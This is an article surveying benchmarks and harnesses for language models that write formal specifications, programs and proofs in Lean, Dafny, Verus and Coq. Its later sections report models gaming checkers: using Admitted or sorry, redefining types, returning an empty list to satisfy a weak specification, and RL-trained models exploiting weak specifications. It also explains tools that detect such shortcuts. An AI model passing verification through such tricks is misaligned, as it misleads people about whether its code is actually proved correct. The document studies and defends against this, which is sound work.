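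To test soundness, the harness checks that the model's postcondition rejects outputs that the reference rejects. If `s` is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and `k` is 2, one wrong output is [1, 2, 4, 4]. The version without the last line accepts this output, so the harness marks that version unsound. To test completeness, the harness checks that the model's postcondition accepts correct outputs.

Lean can often evaluate such a concrete case directly. If the formula still contains a "for all" or "there exists" that Lean can't resolve, a testing tool tries many values for the remaining variables. When that fails too, the harness returns "unknown", and Ye and colleagues show the uncertainty as an error bar.

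Tests can still miss a mistake. The incomplete postcondition above, which forbids the removed number in the output, passes the test whose correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5], because no number occurs twice in the input. Only a test with a repeated number would catch the mistake. VERINA's specification scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

### VERINA scores

At ICLR 2026, Ye and colleagues presented results for ten general models, each given one attempt per task. OpenAI's o3 did best. Its code passed the tests on 72.6% of the tasks and its specifications were sound and complete on 52.3%, but it found a proof on only 4.9%. It got both the code and the specification right on 41.2%, close to the 38% expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated.

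When models had to write the specification, the program and the proof, the best score was 3.2%, or six tasks. The model must prove its program correct against the reference specification, because otherwise it could write a program and a specification that are practically the same text, making the proof trivial. This is a sensible precaution, but no proof then connects the program to the specification the model wrote.

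Ye and colleagues also found that models wrote better code when they could see the reference specification. Seeing the reference code barely helped them write specifications, and sometimes made the results worse.

Proof scores have risen sharply since then. Sosso and colleagues tested several provers on 183 VERINA tasks that they considered free of errors, and Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives results for the company's prover on all 189.

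| System | Tested by | Proofs found |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt | Ye and colleagues | 4.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, one attempt | Ye and colleagues | 11.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | Sosso and colleagues | 136 of 183 (74%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, which builds on Claude Code | Sosso and colleagues | 159 of 183 (87%) |
| Aristotle | Sosso and colleagues | 132 of 183 (72%) |
| Aristotle | Harmonic | 160 of 189 (85%) |

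Harmonic reports a score of 96.8%, which includes 23 tasks where Aristotle proved that the reference program does not meet its specification. In one of them, a function that finds the most frequent numbers in a list breaks the postcondition's rule for ordering ties. If those 23 tasks are impossible, at most 166 can be proved, and Aristotle proved all but six of them. The 183 tasks that Sosso and colleagues used may also include some impossible ones, since they excluded only six.

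These newer results are all for the proof task, with the program and specification supplied. CLEVER provides better evidence of how well newer models write specifications.

### CLEVER: matching a hidden specification

*Clever* (2025) introduced CLEVER, which adapts 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each task has two halves, and the model must succeed in both to solve it. In the first, the model writes a specification from the description and proves it equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. In the second, the model sees the human-written specification, writes a program and proves that the program meets it.

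A specification can give away the program if the model sees it, as in the absolute-value example from the Dafny guide. CLEVER tries to prevent this with specifications that describe the result without computing it. *VeriBench* calls these specifications non-computable, meaning that Lean can't simply run them as programs.

For specifications P and Q, the equivalence theorem has this form, where f is a program and x an input:

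$$\forall f,\ \bigl(\forall x,\ P(f,x)\bigr) \Leftrightarrow \bigl(\forall x,\ Q(f,x)\bigr)$$

In words, a program meets P on every input exactly when it meets Q on every input. Sosso and colleagues point out a loophole in this theorem. Any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent. The following two are an example:

```lean
def IsMax (f : List Nat → Nat) (xs : List Nat) : Prop :=
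  f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ f xs

def IsMin (f : List Nat → Nat) (xs : List Nat) : Prop :=
  f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, f xs ≤ x
```

`IsMax` requires `f` to return the largest element of a list, and `IsMin` the smallest. Both also require `f` to return an element of the empty list, which is impossible. No `f` meets either specification on every input, so both sides of the equivalence are false and the theorem holds. A model could write "smallest" where the description has "largest" and still pass. Comparing P and Q separately at each input would prevent this, because a function that returns 2 on the list [1, 2] satisfies only `IsMax` there. In the tests by Sosso and colleagues, Claude proved two equivalences that held only because both sides were false.

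In the original tests, with a limit of ten minutes, the best systems completed one task of 161. Sosso and colleagues ran three coding agents in 2026, mostly with a limit of one hour, and got these results:

| Tasks of 161 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification judged valid | 159 | 150 | 140 |
| Specification proved equivalent to the hidden one | 67 | 60 | 46 |
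| Program proved correct against the hidden specification | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Both halves, by CLEVER's rule | 59 | 56 | 35 |

Each number for specifications combines several runs, three for Claude and two for the others. "Valid" means that the agent tried to prove the equivalence and then judged its specification a defensible reading of the description. This is a much weaker standard than a proof, because each model judged its own work. Sosso and colleagues did inspect Claude's results, however, and found its arguments sound.

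Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from the hidden specifications. Sosso and colleagues found 80 of them arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers agreed with every finding. Even where the hidden specification and its helper definitions were sound, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 of 80 tasks but could prove only 65 equivalent to the hidden one. In most of the others, the description was ambiguous about something, such as what the function should return for an empty list.

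Sosso and colleagues tried to get around this by asking Claude for all the reasonable readings of a description. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks, but only 15 of them matched. More detailed instructions raised the number of valid specifications from 147 to 157 but lowered the number of matches from 59 to 56.

When the agents wrote programs for their own specifications instead, Claude produced a valid specification and a proved program for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The claim that Claude Code nearly solves CLEVER is therefore reasonable if one trusts these judgments of validity, but by CLEVER's own rule it solves little more than a third. *WybeCoder* reports 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on an imperative version of CLEVER, but that score covers only the program and its proof, not the specification.

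### VeriEquivBench: checking the specification against the code

Writing reference specifications by hand limits the size of a benchmark. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference because it compares the model's specification with the model's own code. Of its 2,389 Dafny problems, 2,174 come from LeetCode, and Claude composed the other 215 from lists of topics.

Dafny's normal check establishes that the code meets the specification. The equivalence check adds the reverse, that the specification allows nothing except what the code does. This example follows one by Zeng and colleagues:

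```dafny
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}

method CheckLarger(a: int, b: int)
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume m >= a;
  var v := Larger(a, b);
  assert v == m;
}
```

`Larger` is correct, but its postcondition is weak because it doesn't mention `b`. In `CheckLarger`, the star gives `m` an arbitrary value, and `assume` restricts it to values that satisfy the postcondition. The assertion that any such value equals the method's result fails because, for inputs 1 and 2, the postcondition allows 5 but `Larger` returns 2. Adding the postconditions `m >= b` and `m == a || m == b` would leave only one possible answer, and the check would pass.

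Dafny uses only a method's postcondition when it reasons about a call to that method, so the check tests whether the specification allows exactly one output for each input. Some good specifications fail this check, such as one that lets a search for a number in an array return any position where the number occurs. Zeng and colleagues illustrate their method with a binary search of this sort, which should fail whenever the array contains repeated values.

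A more serious weakness is that the code and the specification can be wrong in the same way. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, but the model writes code that returns the smaller one and a specification that matches the code, the check passes. Zeng and colleagues' claim that the check has no false positives is therefore true only of the match between code and specification. To test the match with the description, they translate the specification back into ordinary language and let the user decide whether it is what the user wanted. In the experiments, Claude 4 made this decision instead of a user.

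Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of the small Clover programs under this scoring but none of the VeriEquivBench problems, even in four attempts. The new problems are clearly harder, averaging 5.6 independent paths per program, compared with 2.4 in dafny-synthesis. But most of the suite also lacks a known solution that would pass. Claude wrote a detailed specification for each problem, but Zeng and colleagues count only 161 of these as rigorously verified. The other programs come with weaker specifications that Dafny can prove. A score of zero for a 2025 model doesn't show how well current models would do, and it can't be used to rank the models that were tested.

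### VerifyThisBench: seven tools and no reference

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses 41 challenges from VerifyThis, an annual competition in which people have 90 minutes to specify, implement and verify an algorithm. It divides them into 154 tasks and tests models on each one with seven tools, including Dafny, Verus and Frama-C.

The competition scores entries for completeness and elegance as well as correctness, but VerifyThisBench counts a task as passed if the tool reports no errors. Because the model writes the specification, a program with hardly any postconditions can pass. Deng and colleagues separately prompt the model to check whether its code matches the task, but a model that misread the task is unlikely to detect the mismatch.

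Across all tools, the best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% of the tasks on the first try and 9.37% after four rounds of corrections based on error messages. After the corrections, it passed 25.3% with CBMC and 21.4% with Verus, but no more than 9.7% with any other tool. CBMC searches C programs for errors and doesn't need a full specification to do so, which may explain part of its lead.

Deng and colleagues also made an easier version of the benchmark, with 481 tasks in which parts of a human solution are already filled in, but o3-mini's overall score on it was lower, at 6.4%. The easier version has no CBMC or Verus tasks, where o3-mini had done best. Its score on Dafny tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. An overall VerifyThisBench score depends heavily on the mix of tools.

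### VeriBench: one score for three requirements

VeriBench gives the model a Python program with a short description and tests. The model has to write a Lean version of the program, state theorems about it and prove them. The proofs do not cover the Python program, because nothing proves that the two versions behave alike.

The current version has 884 tasks, about half of them in pairs of a vulnerable and a safe function based on a computer security course. One pair copies data into a buffer. If the data doesn't fit, the vulnerable function fails partway, and the safe one doesn't start copying. *VeriBench*'s example theorem states that if the safe function returns a result, the data fits. By itself this is another weak specification, because a function that never returns a result satisfies it.

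The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1, each averaged over the tasks:

- c, the share of files that Lean accepts, even if they contain `sorry`
- p, the share of the model's theorems that it proves without `sorry`, counted as 0 if Lean rejects the file
- m, a rating of how well the theorems match those in a human-reviewed reference file

The score is their geometric mean:

$$S=\sqrt[3]{c\,p\,m}$$

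For OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.4, c is 1.000, p is 0.237 and m is 0.102, so the geometric mean is 0.289. An ordinary average would be 0.446, because the perfect score for compiling would make up for the poor match. If Codex proved every theorem but m stayed at 0.102, its score would rise only to 0.467.

| System | Score | Lean accepts | Proved | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.289 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 |
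| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.224 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single call | 0.209 | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.103 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 |

A verified program is meant to count as a failure if any one part fails, but the published score weakens this principle by averaging each part over all tasks before multiplying. Suppose a system writes correct programs for two tasks, but proves irrelevant theorems in the first and states the right theorems without proving them in the second. Each task on its own scores 0. The averages are 1 for programs, 0.5 for specifications and 0.5 for proofs, and their geometric mean is 0.63.

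The low proof rates probably understate what the agents can do. Sonnet, called once without access to Lean, got 31% of its files accepted and proved about 91% of the theorems in those files (0.282 divided by 0.310). Claude Code, using the same model with feedback from Lean, got every file accepted but proved 11% of its theorems. The rules allow `sorry`, and the agents seem to have used it to get their files accepted. In the CLEVER tests by Sosso and colleagues, where `sorry` counted as failure, Codex with GPT-5.4 proved its program correct against its own specification on 142 of 161 tasks in a single run. VeriBench requires more theorems per task, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

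The match rating should also be read with caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates the theorems from 0 to 10 three times, and the harness keeps the median. No direct test compares this judge with human raters. A different model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61, but the rank correlation was only 0.38. Sonnet also judged its own output in two of the rows above. In addition, a Python file doesn't determine which theorems to state, so an agent may prove useful ones that the reference lacks. A rating of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of a model's theorems are wrong, although models probably do have trouble choosing the right ones.

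VeriBench also has a five-part score, which adds the share of reference programs that pass their tests (about 0.92) and the share of reference theorems with a complete proof (about 0.57). These two parts raise Codex's score from 0.289 to 0.417 without any change in its work, so the three-part score is the better measure of an agent. Both scores cover 176 evaluation units rather than all 884 tasks. Two conference listings give the suite's size as 896 and 452 tasks, so a VeriBench result is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

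### Four ways to judge a specification

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a sound reference covers only non-empty lists. The four methods would treat some possible specifications as follows:

| The model's specification | Hidden reference | Tests | Equivalence with the code | Careful human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least as large as every element | Rejects | Reject, if one has too large an output | Rejects | Rejects |
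| The result is the smallest element, and the code agrees | Rejects | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| The result is the largest element, or 0 for an empty list | Rejects | Depends on the test for an empty list | Accepts, if the code returns 0 | Probably accepts |
| A correct specification, but the reference is wrong | Rejects | Accept, if the tests are right | Accepts, if Dafny finds the proof | Accepts |

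A proof of equivalence to a hidden reference gives the most certainty, since it covers every input and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But CLEVER shows that faulty or arbitrary references can make the result much less reliable. I would therefore trust a pass more than a failure, provided some program can meet the specification.

Tests are easy to run, and their results don't depend on how a specification is phrased. A failed test gives a concrete input and output, so the rejection is easy to check. But tests can miss errors in cases nobody thought to include. Some specifications also can't be evaluated on concrete values, which is why VeriBench uses a language model to judge theorems instead.

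Comparing the specification with the code is the only one of these methods that works on thousands of new problems without an expert writing anything for each one. It is good at finding weak specifications but can't detect a misunderstanding of the task, because the same model wrote both. It is most useful when somebody has already tested the code independently.

Having people read a specification is the most direct way to check whether it captures what somebody wanted, but it is slow and people overlook errors. People wrote CLEVER's faulty references, and at least two of VERINA's developers reviewed each task in which Aristotle later found a mismatch. People seem better at confirming an error than at finding one, since CLEVER's developers accepted all the findings once they saw the arguments. Having models look for errors and people decide whether they are real would make better use of both.

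Sosso and colleagues recommend combining methods, including having a model write and verify a program for its own specification. In their tests, this exposed contradictory and weak specifications that the equivalence proof had missed. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) also combines two checks in a suite of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. A solution counts only if the verifier accepts it and its specification covers the requirements in the description, so a model can't pass by verifying a program against a specification that is too weak.

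## Writing a program and its proof from a given specification in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In vericoding, the model is given a specification and writes the program and its proof, which avoids the difficulty of judging a specification written by the model. Bursuc and colleagues named the task in 2025, when they released the largest suite of this kind. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but these figures are a poor basis for ranking the three languages.

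### 12,504 specifications, many of them translated

The suite has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Of these, 10,868 passed the checks on compiling, formatting and quality. Bursuc and colleagues also released the rest, for anyone studying how to repair faulty specifications.

Some tasks come from the earlier verification suites DafnyBench, VERINA, CLEVER and VerifiedCogen (a JetBrains collection of Verus programs). For these, Bursuc and colleagues deleted the implementations, lemmas and proofs. Other tasks started as Python exercises from APPS and HumanEval or as documentation for NumPy, a numerical library, so a language model first had to write a formal specification. The team wrote one source, BigNum, from scratch.

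A language model then translated specifications from one language to another, using compiler errors to correct its output. A second step used a model as a judge to compare each translation with the original, mainly to catch changes that made a task trivial, such as replacing a postcondition with `true`. The judge missed some of these changes. One Dafny task used helper functions that had no bodies, including one that splits the input into lines. The Verus translation supplied bodies, but its line-splitting function always returns the single word "dummy", and its test for valid input accepts everything.

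### From specification to verified program

BigNum covers arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography relies on. This Lean task, slightly rewritten, is to add two numbers stored as lists of bits:

```lean
def isBits (v : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, i < v.length → v[i]? = some 0 ∨ v[i]? = some 1

def value : List Int → Nat
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => x.toNat + 2 * value xs

def add (v w : List Int) : List Int := sorry

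theorem add_spec (v w : List Int)
    (hv : isBits v) (hw : isBits w) :
    isBits (add v w) ∧
      value (add v w) = value v + value w := by
  sorry
```

The lowest bit comes first, so `value [0, 1, 1]` is 0 + 2 + 4, or 6. The first `sorry` stands for the program and the second for the proof. The model may also add helper functions and lemmas in a marked place. The harness then works as follows:

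1. **Generate.** The model reads the file and returns one piece of text for each gap.
2. **Validate.** A script searches these pieces for known ways around the checker, such as `sorry` in Lean or `assume` in Dafny.
3. **Verify.** The harness inserts the pieces into the original file and runs Dafny, Verus or Lean.
4. **Repair.** If either check fails, the model gets the error messages, the original file and its latest attempt, and tries again.

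A model had five attempts per task, or ten on BigNum. It fills gaps in the file instead of returning the whole file, so it can't change the specification or, as in DafnyBench, someone else's code.

Models usually wrote a plausible implementation but had more trouble with the proof. Longer answers failed more often, but the length of the specification was a poor predictor of failure. Adding a plain-language description didn't help. At least one model solved 87.3% of the 157 VERINA tasks in Dafny without the description and 86.6% with it.

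### FVAPPS

The largest source, FVAPPS, supplies 4,006 of the 6,368 usable Lean tasks and none of the Dafny or Verus tasks. Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta created it by using language models to turn the training half of APPS into Lean tasks with formal specifications. Some tasks require several functions that work together. In one, the model has to write functions that insert numbers into a heap and remove them, then prove that removing the numbers one by one produces a sorted list.

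Bursuc and colleagues scored FVAPPS separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 12.7%. FVAPPS also includes unit tests, hidden from the model, that could catch some of the trivial solutions. It is unclear whether the tests counted towards these scores, because Bursuc and colleagues write in the main text that they did not and in the appendix that they did.

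### Model unions and single models

The headline rates are unions of nine models.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean, without FVAPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

On most tasks, a union of the nine models' results allows up to 45 attempts, five from each model, and a user would have to pay for all nine. The single-model scores better show what one model could do in 2025.

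The decision to leave out FVAPPS matters a great deal. With it, GPT-5's Lean score would be about 30.5%, almost the same as its score in Verus. The unions for the individual sources also show a less orderly picture than the totals:

| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, test half | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| NumPy, simple format | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
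| NumPy, Hoare triples | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |

Dafny leads on every source. Lean roughly ties with Verus on two sources and beats it on two others. Much of Verus's overall lead comes from the 603 NumPy tasks, whose Lean versions are written as Hoare triples (a precondition, a program and a postcondition). The triples use a Lean feature so new that the models had probably seen few examples of it. Without the NumPy tasks, the share of tasks solved by at least one model would be about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean.

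### What the successful answers proved

To check whether passing answers solved the intended task, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen ones for each language and source. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations, so about a quarter of the inspected passes were for a different task from the one intended. These shares can't simply be subtracted from the reported pass rates, because the sample was small (about 120 answers) and gave a source with 58 tasks as much weight as one with 677.

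A CLEVER task shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The model has to sort a list `l` and remove duplicates. Besides being sorted, the result has to satisfy this condition:

```lean
∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)
```

The result was meant to contain every element of `l` exactly once. But if `result` is empty, no `x` is in it and no `x` occurs in it once, so both sides are false and the condition holds for any `l`. A model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted it.

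Training can teach models to exploit weak specifications routinely. Tan trained open models with reinforcement learning on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, and their reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the apparent progress came from such exploits. After Tan filtered out vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to Dafny's errors over several turns, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A suite with some weak specifications may therefore inflate the score of a model trained on similar tasks more than it inflates the scores of the models in the 2025 tests.

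### Different tasks under the same name

Translation also made some tasks much harder in one language than in another. One task in the vericoding suite is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array, and *AlgoVeri* compares its three versions. The Dafny and Verus versions only require the answer to lie between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean version requires the correct length.

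The Lean tasks in HumanEval use specifications that people wrote for CLEVER, while a model generated the Dafny specifications from the Python exercises. Comparing the 93.2% for Dafny with the 8.1% for Lean therefore means comparing two sets of specifications as well as two languages.

Some differences favour Lean. In the Dafny and Verus versions of the BigNum task above, the function that computes the value of a bit list is a ghost function, which exists only for the proof, and the program can't call it. The Lean version has no such restriction, so a model can turn both lists into ordinary numbers, add them and convert the sum back, which avoids the algorithm the task was meant to test. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) includes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 that does this on a closely related task.

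Verus separates mathematical types, which only specifications can use, from the Rust types of the running program, and translations into Verus sometimes confused the two. A quality check flagged 150 of the 440 tasks translated from DafnyBench for this reason, and some of these may have no solution.

### AlgoVeri: the same specifications in all three languages

The AlgoVeri suite removes many of these differences. Experts wrote matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 classical algorithms, covering sorting, data structures, graph problems, dynamic programming and some mathematics. For the longest increasing subsequence, every version requires that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer. For some of the hardest tasks, the team also used Lean to prove that each clause of the specification can be satisfied and that dropping it would allow unintended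 behaviour.

A specification of sorting can't tell bubble sort from merge sort. After verification, a language model therefore checks whether the program uses the algorithm in the description. In this table from the June 2026 version, the first figure in each cell is the share of tasks verified and the second is the share that also passed this check:

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
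|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, any of ten runs | 15 per run | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

Some answers failed the second check because they used a trick to bypass the verifier. Others failed because they implemented a simpler algorithm, such as a union-find structure (which keeps track of merged groups) without the step that makes it fast. These simpler programs are still correct and verified. The table combines both kinds of failure, so the share of programs that are correct and verified without a trick lies between the two figures in each cell.

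Dafny is clearly ahead even with matching specifications, so poor translation can't explain its whole lead in the 2025 results. The order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. By the stricter measure, Gemini solved 19 tasks in Verus and 6 in Lean, Codex solved 9 in each, and GPT-OSS solved 8 in Verus and 11 in Lean. With only 77 tasks, each success adds 1.3 percentage points.

The work differs between languages even when the specifications match. Verus programs use machine integers, so the model also has to rule out overflow, which can't happen with Dafny's unbounded integers. The team acknowledges that keeping the specifications aligned sometimes led to a style unnatural in Lean. Still, AlgoVeri is a much fairer comparison than the 2025 suite. It is also harder, since many of its proofs depend on a property of a whole structure, such as the balance of a red-black tree (a kind of search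 tree). Models did worst on graph algorithms and advanced data structures.

### Three explanations for the Lean gap

Automation seems to explain only part of Dafny's lead over Lean. Z3 fills in many steps that a Lean user has to prove with tactics, but Verus also relies on a solver, and its AlgoVeri scores are much closer to Lean's than to Dafny's. A solver can help only once a file parses, which may explain the difference between Dafny and Verus. Gemini fixed most syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds and could then concentrate on the proof, but in Verus such errors persisted through all 15 rounds.

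Bursuc and colleagues attribute most of the gap to training, because the models' Lean training data was mainly mathematics and included little verified code. In AlgoVeri, Gemini often cited Lean lemmas that do not exist, which fits this explanation. However, the same errors could also occur if the model can identify roughly which lemma it needs but has no way to look up the name.

The third explanation is the set-up, since the 2025 harness rarely showed models the proof state. Yao's experiments test this best because they change the set-up but keep the model the same. They use 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding suite, taken from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and VERINA.

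| Set-up for GPT-5.4 | Solved, of 423 |
|---|---|
| Original loop, five attempts, reasoning off | 24.6% |
| Agent, 10 model calls | 60.3% |
| Agent, 50 model calls | 95.0% |
| Best tree search, 50 model calls | 88.2% |

In the original loop, GPT-5.4 did hardly better than GPT-5 had on the same tasks (22.5%). Unlike that loop, the agent could reason before answering, kept the whole conversation, and could search Mathlib. Yao introduced all three changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. More frequent feedback from Lean can't explain the first jump, because even when the agent used all ten calls on a task, it submitted code fewer than four times on average, compared with up to five in the original loop. It spent most of its calls searching for lemmas.

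The increase from 60.3% to 95.0% came entirely from allowing more calls, and here repeated feedback probably did matter. The effect was largest on BigNum, where the agent had solved 12 of 62 tasks after 10 calls, 20 after 20, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suspects that the model spent its early calls on unpromising strategies before changing its approach.

Tree search was an attempt to speed up that change of direction. A parent agent chose among several approaches and assigned them to subagents. In the first version, subagents received the partial proof but not the searches that had led to it, so they repeated much of that work. The system solved only 67.8% of the tasks. Letting subagents inherit earlier conversations raised this to 88.2%, still below the simple agent. Tree search was slightly ahead on BigNum after 20 calls, but letting one agent continue without interruption worked better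 on the hardest tasks.

The same GPT-5.4 model scored both 24.6% and 95.0%, so a lack of training on verified code can't have been the main obstacle on these tasks. Tan found a smaller gain with a system that split Lean proofs into subgoals and revised them, which raised a fixed model's pass rate on a pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2%.

Several things limit how far Yao's result extends. The tasks may have entered GPT-5.4's later training, and VERINA was public before the model's stated knowledge cut-off. On BigNum, the shortcut through ordinary numbers may have helped the agent. Most importantly, Yao tested only Lean. The agent's 95.0% exceeds the roughly 85% that nine models solved between them on the Dafny versions of the same three sources in 2025, but a similar agent would presumably do better in Dafny too.

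### A RISC-V interpreter in Coq and Dafny

In one small experiment, *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) gave an agent the same job with a proof assistant and with an automatic verifier. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, had 30 minutes to build an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design, from requirements in ordinary language. It also wrote its own specifications, so the experiment goes beyond vericoding.

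The Coq version separates the instruction logic from input and output. One instruction, for example, jumps to an address computed from a register and saves the return address. The agent wrote this instruction as a function from one machine state to the next. It then proved that the new address is correct, that its lowest bit is zero, and that memory and all other registers stay the same. A tool converted the Coq functions to C++, and 88 lines of unverified code connected them to input and output.

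The agent finished within the limit, with 1,859 lines of Coq that became 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests written by the model, and 12 hours of automatic testing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs. These checks also test the conversion to C++, which the Coq proofs don't cover.

In Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines but ran out of time before verifying them all. The solver kept timing out without indicating what was wrong, and the agent tried one condition after another. When a Coq proof failed, the agent saw the goal that remained. Fang and Xiong conclude that explicit proofs suit language-model agents better than solvers do.

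One run with each tool is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. The agent wrote separate specifications for the two versions, so one set may have been easier to prove, and Dafny might have succeeded with a longer limit. The result shows that a proof assistant with weaker automation need not be at a disadvantage when the model is shown what remains to be proved.

It also seems to conflict with AlgoVeri, where Dafny's errors were the easiest to repair. Task size may explain the difference. On a single algorithm, Dafny can often identify the assertion that failed, so the model has something specific to fix. A whole interpreter gives the solver far more to prove, and a timeout gives the model much less information. Running the same agent on AlgoVeri in all three languages, with equal time and access to the proof state in Lean, would better test how much the language itself matters.

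## Checking that a submitted proof was not obtained by a shortcut

A score is meaningful only if every accepted answer proves the original statement, and an answer can compile without doing so. In the miniF2F test by Baudart and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had no tool except the Coq compiler. It correctly proved 198 of the 244 problems and wrote another 20 proofs that compiled but were invalid. In 14 of these, the model had used `Admitted`, a Coq command that accepts a theorem without a proof. In the other six, it had redefined a type to get around the theorem. A harness that checked only for compiler errors would have reported a success rate of about 89% instead of 81%.

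The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible default for a benchmark even without any intent to deceive, because repeated attempts and reinforcement learning both select for whatever the checker accepts.

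A judge should run four checks, starting with the statement, because a perfect proof of a different theorem is worth nothing:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The statement and its definitions are unchanged | The answer addresses the theorem that the benchmark set | A mistake in the benchmark's own statement |
| No step lacks a proof | Every lemma behind the theorem has a proof too | A new axiom that does the work of a proof |
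| The proof adds no axioms | The theorem rests only on the standard axioms | A theorem that the submission inserted without the kernel's approval |
| An independent checker accepts the finished proof | Two or more programs agree on every step | Bugs that affect all the checkers at once |

### Comparing the statement with the original

Comparing the text of the theorem is not enough, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. In the sorting example at the start, a theorem that `mySort` satisfies `Sorts` would look the same even if a submission weakened the definition of `Sorts`.

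Lean's developers built comparator, the program that judges lean-eval entries, to catch such changes. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, describes how it works:

1. The judge writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The entrant supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and exports the results as data.
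3. It confirms that every declaration the statement uses, directly or indirectly, is the same in both exports.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel, and through another kernel if the judge has switched that on.

The judge must not compile the solution on the same machine before running comparator, because the solution could tamper with the challenge file during compilation. If the challenge leaves a definition for the solution to fill in, as PutnamBench does with answers, comparator checks the definition's name, type and axioms but not whether it is an acceptable answer.

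SafeVerify is an older tool by a Lean forum user called GasStationManager. PutnamBench's maintainers have used it on some leaderboard submissions, and it has special versions for checking the published proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover. Mistral publishes its own variant, but Reservoir's *SafeVerify* doesn't describe the changes. The tool compares a compiled target file with a compiled submission. Every declaration in the target must reappear with the same name and type, and finished definitions must keep their bodies. A definition that depends on a `sorry` may change, even if its own text was complete, so benchmark builders must account for this when arranging their files. SafeVerify also rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which might loop forever.

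SafeVerify trusts any file the submission imports. Jason Rute pointed this out in the discussion with Spitters and colleagues and thought comparator handled such proofs correctly. Rute also warned that all these tools can reject a proof over a trivial difference. A judge should therefore look at a rejected proof before treating it as an attempt to cheat.

rocq-mcp, the set of Coq tools that Baudart and colleagues built after the miniF2F test, takes a different approach. Its verification tool wraps the submission in a module, a separate compartment of the file, and then tries to prove the original theorem outside the module by applying the one inside. If the submission has changed a definition, the two theorems don't match and the attempt fails. This wrongly rejected proofs of two Putnam problems that involved custom inductive types, because Coq treats a type declared inside the module as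 different from an identical one outside. The developers later added a second phase for such cases.

### Finding unproved steps and new axioms

In Lean, one command covers both checks. Lean turns every `sorry` and every unfinished proof into an axiom called `sorryAx`, and `#print axioms` lists all the axioms behind a theorem, including those that come in through its lemmas:

```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n < n + 1 := sorry

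theorem five_lt_six : 5 < 6 := helper 5

#print axioms five_lt_six
```

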